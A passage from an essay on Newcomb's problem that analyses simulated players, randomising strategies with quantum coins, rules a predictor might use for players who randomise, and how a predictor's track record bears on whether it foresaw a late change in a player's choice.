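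The assumption that a simulated player would care about the real one is easier to resist than Neal suggests. If the simulated player cares only about herself, nothing she does matters to her, because the predictor will switch her off as soon as she has chosen. She may as well choose as if she were real, and CDT then recommends two boxes. Neal doubts that such selfishness is coherent, since the real player is nearly identical to her. But people commonly care more about themselves than about anyone who resembles them, however closely. The argument also does not extend to the two copies of the embezzler, because each wants money only for herself. Whichever copy she is, she gets $1,000 more by changing the payment, so not knowing which she is gives a causal theorist no reason to leave it alone.

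A player who could tell whether she was the simulation could outsmart the predictor. Suppose the simulation leaves out smells, and Ruth plans to take both boxes if she smells coffee and one if she doesn't. The simulated Ruth smells nothing and takes one box, so the predictor fills it. The real Ruth smells coffee, takes both and gets $1,001,000. This works only if the predictor relies on the simulation's answer without examining the plan behind it.

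### When several simulations vote

Neal then considers a predictor whose simulations are unreliable, so that it runs three and goes by the majority. He supposes that the real player and all three simulated ones choose at random, each taking one box with probability p. The probability that most of the simulated players take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the real player can expect

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p).

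Taking one box every time gives $1,000,000. But the best value of p is slightly below 1, at about 0.99983, and it gives $1,000,000.08.

The eight cents come from the way the vote works. The real player gains $1,000 whenever her random choice is to take both boxes, which happens about once in 6,000 games. A single simulated player who takes both does no harm, because the other two outvote her. The real player loses the million only if at least two simulated players take both in the same game, which happens about once in 12 million games. A player who doesn't know which of the four she is reaches the same value of p by balancing a one-in-four chance of being real against a three-in-four chance of being simulated.

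Neal thinks this refutes the idea that the real and simulated players are one person who must always make the same choice. He is right, because the eight cents depend on their sometimes choosing differently. But all four follow the same rule, taking one box with probability 0.99983, and only the random results differ. By the standards in the table, they have the same procedure but don't always give the same answer.

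### If the real player changes after the simulation ends

Suppose the simulation takes one box, the predictor seals the million in its box, and a branch then hits the real Ruth. She can reason that no branch hit the simulated Ruth, so she must be the real one. This reduces s to zero and removes CDT's reason for one-boxing. If the predictor relied only on the simulation, the million is probably there, and she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

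Ruth's reasoning works only if the predictor's simulations never include such accidents. A predictor that can't foresee what will happen to a player might add random accidents to some of its simulations. A simulated Ruth with a sore head would then also conclude that she was real, take both boxes and cost the real Ruth the million.

We can work out how common simulated branches would have to be to change the advice. Say that a branch hits the real player with probability b and the simulated player with probability c, and that before the blow she thought herself equally likely to be either. After it,

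s = c/(b + c).

This is above K/(M + K) whenever c is more than b × K/M, which is one thousandth of b. If a branch hits one real player in 10,000, the predictor only has to include a branch in slightly more than one simulation in ten million. A causal theorist who knew this and wanted the real player to have the money should still take one box after the branch has hit her.

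## What an escape is worth when chance or an unforeseen event is involved

A predictor that adds random accidents to its simulations is using chance against the player, and she can use chance too. If she decides by flipping a coin, the predictor can't predict which boxes she will take, even if she shows it her whole plan.

### A coin the predictor can't foresee

In the online essay *Cheating Omega*, the player commits before the game to tossing two quantum coins, which land heads or tails according to a quantum measurement. She takes both boxes if she gets two tails and only the opaque box otherwise. The predictor can read this plan but can't foresee the tosses. To be right as often as possible, it should predict that she will take only the opaque box, which has a three-in-four chance of happening, just as someone drawing sweets from an urn with three purple ones for every yellow should guess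 purple every time. So the predictor puts the million in the opaque box.

In this section, let p be the probability that she takes both boxes. As long as p is below one half, she always gets M, and she gets K as well in a proportion p of her games:

expected payoff = M + p × K.

With two coins, p is 1/4 and she can expect $1,000,250. With odds closer to one half, she can get as close as she likes to $1,000,500. But if p goes above one half, the predictor forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. At 0.51 she can expect only $510, so it would be foolish to risk going above one half for a few more cents.

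When the coins come up tails twice, she has outsmarted the predictor. It forecast one-boxing, but she took both boxes as planned and left with $1,001,000. Unlike a bribe or a secret intention to switch, this plan works even if the predictor knows about it. But it gains her only $500 a game on average at most. If the predictor forecasts the act itself, the plan leaves her worse off on average than simply taking one box, because that predictor foresees the coins too.

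The $250 gain doesn't require a flawless predictor. *Cheating Omega* considers one that reverses its forecast at random in 1% of games. A one-boxer can then expect $990,000, the player with two coins $990,250, and a two-boxer $11,000. If the predictor reverses 49.9% of its forecasts, the figures are $501,000, $501,250 and $500,000. The essay also claims that a randomising player can match the two-boxer's advantage over a predictor that merely guesses, but it wrongly values two-boxing against such a predictor at $500,500. The correct figure is $501,000, which is $1,000 more than one-boxing is worth, whereas randomising is worth at most $500 more than one-boxing.

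The plan is hard to carry out because, unless she gets two tails, she has to leave $1,000 behind even though she can work out that the opaque box is full. Neal makes the underlying point about a player who has decided to take one box with probability 0.8. That player can deduce that the predictor forecast one-boxing, so she can be certain that the forecast will be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. Evidential and causal decision theory then both recommend ignoring the coin and taking both boxes, just as they both recommended two-boxing when the boxes were transparent. But a predictor that expects her to follow this advice will leave the opaque box empty. She therefore needs a commitment that the predictor can find at the examination, such as a contract to pay a friend $5,000 if she takes both boxes without having tossed two tails.

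The predictor must also be unable to foresee how the coin lands. A computer program that produces random-looking numbers won't do, because anyone with the program can produce the same numbers. A calculation in the player's head won't do either. Neal imagines someone who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She may not know the sum in advance, but a predictor can look the number up. Quantum coins are much better. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson argues that experiments based on the physicist John Bell's work in the 1960s are evidence that no hidden pattern governs quantum measurements. He makes a few general assumptions, such as that the results aren't rigged to mislead the experimenters, but he doesn't assume that quantum mechanics is the final theory.

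### What the predictor does with players who randomise

Newcomb's rule for filling the box covers forecasts of one-boxing and two-boxing, but not a forecast that the player will let a coin decide. *Cheating Omega* assumes that the predictor then bets on the likelier act, but Nozick had already closed off this escape in his original article. He repeats the condition in Gardner's column, where the predictor leaves the box empty if it foresees that the player will base her choice on "some random event." Aaronson proposes a milder rule, under which the predictor puts in the million with a probability equal to the player's chance of taking one box.

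A predictor might also foresee the coin. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on an explanatory website, suggests this as an alternative to leaving the box empty, because the empty-box rule makes the payoff depend on how the player chooses and not only on what she chooses. For p below one half, the expected payoffs are:

| What the predictor does | Expected payoff | p = 1/4 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
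| Bets on the likelier act | M + pK | $1,000,250 | $1,000,010 |
| Leaves the box empty (Nozick) | pK | $250 | $10 |
| Fills it with her probability of one-boxing (Aaronson) | (1 − p)M + pK | $750,250 | $990,010 |
| Foresees the coin (Arbital) | (1 − p)M + pK | $750,250 | $990,010 |

The last two rows have the same averages, but these come from different payoffs. A player who tosses two coins against a predictor that foresees them always gets either $1,000,000 or $1,000. Under Aaronson's rule she also gets nothing in three games out of 16 and $1,001,000 in another three. In both rows, raising p lowers her average, so if she chooses p in advance she should choose zero.

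Neal objects to Nozick's rule as an unmotivated restriction, comparing it to leaving the box empty for any player whose deliberations involve logarithms. People often make decisions in games by randomising, so it is odd to forbid it. He adds that the question rarely matters, because the usual arguments lead a player to prefer one box or two, and an indifferent player can just pick. His exceptions are Newcomb insurance and the predictor that takes a vote among several unreliable simulations.

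Neal is right that a ban on randomising needs a reason, though the predictor has one. If many players toss coins, its record will get worse, and later players will have less reason to take it seriously. But Aaronson's rule already makes randomising unprofitable, without leaving a player who one-boxes 99% of the time with only $10.

Aaronson's rule discourages players from tossing coins to decide, but it makes the predictor less accurate. Against the player with two coins, a predictor that bets on her more likely act is right 75% of the time, while one that follows the rule and matches her probabilities is right 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Neal notes that accuracy under the rule can fall as low as one half.

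Whether the predictor has become worse depends on the standard we use. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson counts a system as predictable if some physically possible technology could, without destroying the system, give well-calibrated probabilities for what it will do. For example, things given a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time. By this standard, a predictor that gives our player a 25% chance of taking both boxes has predicted her as well as anyone could. She can still beat its forecast of the act, because it has only a probability to go on and must either fill the box or leave it empty.

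One reader of *Cheating Omega* suggested an even stricter predictor, which fills the box only for players who will take one box with probability 1. Another replied that nobody would qualify, since anyone might die before choosing. The discussion then moved to a requirement of more than 99.95%, under which a player who randomises as much as the rule allows gains less than 50 cents on average.

### Planning to exploit a surprise

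The same arithmetic applies to a player without a coin whose policy is "take one box unless something unforeseeable happens." The computer program that takes both boxes when it finds damage to its memory follows this policy. Suppose such an event happens in one game in 100, the player always recognises it, and the predictor predicts whatever she is most likely to do. Then p is 0.01 and the policy adds $10 to her expected winnings.

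The $10 is an average over all her games. She gains the full $1,000 in the one game in 100 where the event happens, and nothing in the other 99. She can correctly say that an accident made her $1,000 in that game, but she would be exaggerating if she said the policy was worth $1,000.

She could try to make the surprise more frequent by arranging it herself, for example by pointing a telescope at a star 100 light years away and letting its light determine her choice. This uses George Fredericks's objection as a strategy. When the box was sealed, the light that would reach her an hour later was still about a billion kilometres from Earth, so the predictor could not have seen it. Even a colleague near the star could not have sent word faster than the light.

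Even a distant star doesn't help her if it shines steadily, because the predictor can judge tonight's brightness from last night's. She has to use something that earlier light doesn't reveal, such as the last digit of the number of photons that arrive in a given second. If she takes both boxes when that digit is 0, 1, 2 or 3, then p is 0.4, and she can expect $1,000,400 from a predictor that predicts the more likely act. The star then serves the same purpose as a coin, and the predictor can apply any of the rules in the table to it.

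Some people conclude from cases like the star that Newcomb's problem is impossible, because a predictor would have to simulate the whole universe to be sure of her choice. Like Fredericks's objection, this argument rules out only a physical predictor that can never be wrong.

### Players who can't make up their minds

A player's own indecision might make her choice as unpredictable as a coin flip. If the amount in the transparent box rose from one cent to $100 million, almost every one-boxer would switch to two boxes at some point. At that point, her choice may depend on a passing distraction or on thermal noise in her brain, and even a very detailed simulation could get it wrong. If so, no physical predictor can be perfect for every player and every prize.

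That seems correct, but the usual K of $1,000 is far below the point where an evidential theorist switches. She prefers one box as long as K is below (2R − 1) × M, which is $800,000 when R is 0.9. When K equals that amount she is indifferent, but her indifference is unstable. If it makes her choice unpredictable, R falls to one half for her, and taking both boxes is then better by the full $800,000.

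Someone can also be undecided at $1,000 because both arguments seem equally good to her. Her indecision is less useful than a coin with known odds, because she doesn't know which way she leans. If she would take both boxes 45% of the time, a predictor that bets on the likelier act fills the box, and she can expect $1,000,450. If she would take both 55% of the time, it leaves the box empty, and she can expect $550. If she thinks these two cases are equally likely, she can expect about $500,500, roughly half of what a firm one-boxer gets.

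### Was the change foreseen?

The examples so far assume that the player knows what the predictor could foresee, but often she won't. After the branch hits her, Ruth may not know whether the predictor noticed that it was rotten. She knows that something has changed, but not whether the predictor already took the change into account.

As before, s is her probability that the forecast still varies with what she chooses. For simplicity, assume that if it does vary, it is always right. If it doesn't, the link between her choice and the forecast has broken, and the opaque box is full with some probability c whichever choice she makes. Under EDT the two acts are worth:

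One-boxing: s × M + (1 − s) × c × M

Two-boxing: (1 − s) × c × M + K

The terms with c cancel, so one-boxing is better by

s × M − K.

Two-boxing therefore wins only if s is below K/M, which is 0.001 in the standard game. If Ruth thinks there is even a 1% chance that the predictor allowed for the branch, one-boxing is better by $9,000. When the organiser raises the transparent box to $400,000, the threshold becomes 0.4, and a player with moderate doubts about the predictor's foresight should take both.

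The player needs to estimate the chance that the link survives, but she doesn't need to know c. If the link has broken, a box filled for her old self adds the same amount to her payoff whichever act she chooses. If a surviving link is imperfect, the threshold rises to K/((2R − 1) × M). For an R of 0.9, this is 0.00125 in the standard game and 0.5 in the $400,000 game.

CDT recommends taking both boxes at every value of s, including 1, unless her choice may affect the contents. It may do so if she could be the simulation or if the predictor hasn't finished moving. Otherwise, the two theories agree when s is below K/M, and when s is above K/M they disagree just as they do in the original problem.

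The calculation assumes that the contents are independent of the act where the link is broken. This can be false even when the predictor foresaw nothing. Suppose the organiser's increase to $400,000 surprises everyone, but people who would have taken one box for the old prizes are still somewhat more likely to take one for the new. Then a player who doesn't know her own earlier inclination learns something about the box from her choice. If the box is full for 90% of those who take one and 40% of those who take both, one-boxing is worth $900,000 to her under EDT and two-boxing $800,000, even though she sets s at zero because she thinks the predictor didn't foresee the increase. A player who clearly remembers what she would have done before the increase avoids this problem, because she learns nothing more about her old choice from her new one.

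The K/M rule also shows when a policy of exploiting surprises is worth having. Imagine that an event the predictor couldn't foresee leads the player to take both boxes in a proportion u of her games, and that an event it did foresee does so in a proportion f. She gains K each time in the first case. In the second she finds the box empty and loses M − K compared with a one-boxer. The policy pays if

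u × K > f × (M − K), that is, when f/(f + u) < K/M.

The fraction f/(f + u) is s, the probability that the predictor foresaw the event, given that an event has happened. The advice a player should give herself before the game therefore matches the advice EDT gives her after the surprise. This advice is also demanding, because with u at 0.01, the policy's $10 disappears if the predictor foresees even one such event in 100,000 games.

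### What the predictor's record says about s

Ruth might look to earlier players for guidance. Suppose ten of them changed after the examination in ways that altered their choice, and the predictor was still right about all ten. A forecast based only on their state at the examination would have been wrong each time, so the predictor's success is evidence that it allows for such changes.

Laplace's rule of succession turns a record like this into a probability. After k successes in n trials, the probability of success in the next is

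(k + 1)/(n + 2),

provided that the cases are alike and that we began by treating every success rate as equally likely. Ten out of ten gives 11/12. If Ruth uses this as her s, one-boxing is better under EDT by about $916,000 in the standard game and by about $517,000 in the $400,000 game.

She should check which way the players changed in the ten successes. If they all switched from one-boxing to two-boxing, a predictor that forecast two-boxing for everybody would have been right ten times without foreseeing anything. The record is much better evidence of foresight if some players switched from two-boxing to one-boxing.

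With no record, Laplace's rule gives one half, which is above the threshold in both games, so an evidential theorist takes one box. After one altered player whom the predictor got wrong, it gives one third, which is low enough for her to take two boxes in the $400,000 game. In the standard game, she would need 999 such failures and no successes before s fell below 0.001, because she would be risking a million dollars for $1,000. But the rule only takes past results into account. If Ruth knows that her choice depends on light the predictor couldn't have received, she has a reason for a very low s that doesn't come from counting failures.

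The predictor's record in Newcomb's problem is usually about other people. A thousand players each chose as predicted. If nothing disturbed them, perfect forecasts from the examined state would have been right every time, and so would perfect forecasts of the act. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the predictor forecasts the act should therefore still think so after hearing about the record. With s still at 0.2, she should take one box in the standard game and both boxes in the $400,000 game.

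Neal points out that a higher R makes it harder for a player to believe that she is a special case. If the predictor is right about 90% of people, she may suspect that she is in the other 10%, but it is harder to believe that she is in the other 0.01%. This is sensible for a player with no reason to think herself unusual, but Ruth has a reason, because a branch has just hit her. If this happens to one player in 20,000, a predictor could be wrong about every one of them and still be right about 99.995% of players.

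Real records may be more informative than this, because everyday events can change a player's choice after the examination. Suppose that phone calls, headaches and second thoughts prompted by a stranger do this to one player in 200. A predictor that missed all of these changes would have less than a 1% chance of getting through a thousand games without an error, so an unbroken record would raise our 20% to about 97%. But the record would be evidence of foresight about everyday events. A player whose organiser has for the first time ever replaced $1,000 with $400,000 can't assume that this foresight extends to her case.

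She should also ask how the predictor chose its players. At the end of *Cheating Omega*, the predictor announces that it has only been tossing a coin, and that it destroys the universe whenever it is wrong, so any survivor will see a perfect record. A predictor could also get a perfect record by turning away everyone it found hard to read. Its record would then be evidence of how well it predicts the kind of people it accepted, but little evidence of how well it predicts a player who seemed predictable when examined and was then hit by a branch on the way to the boxes.
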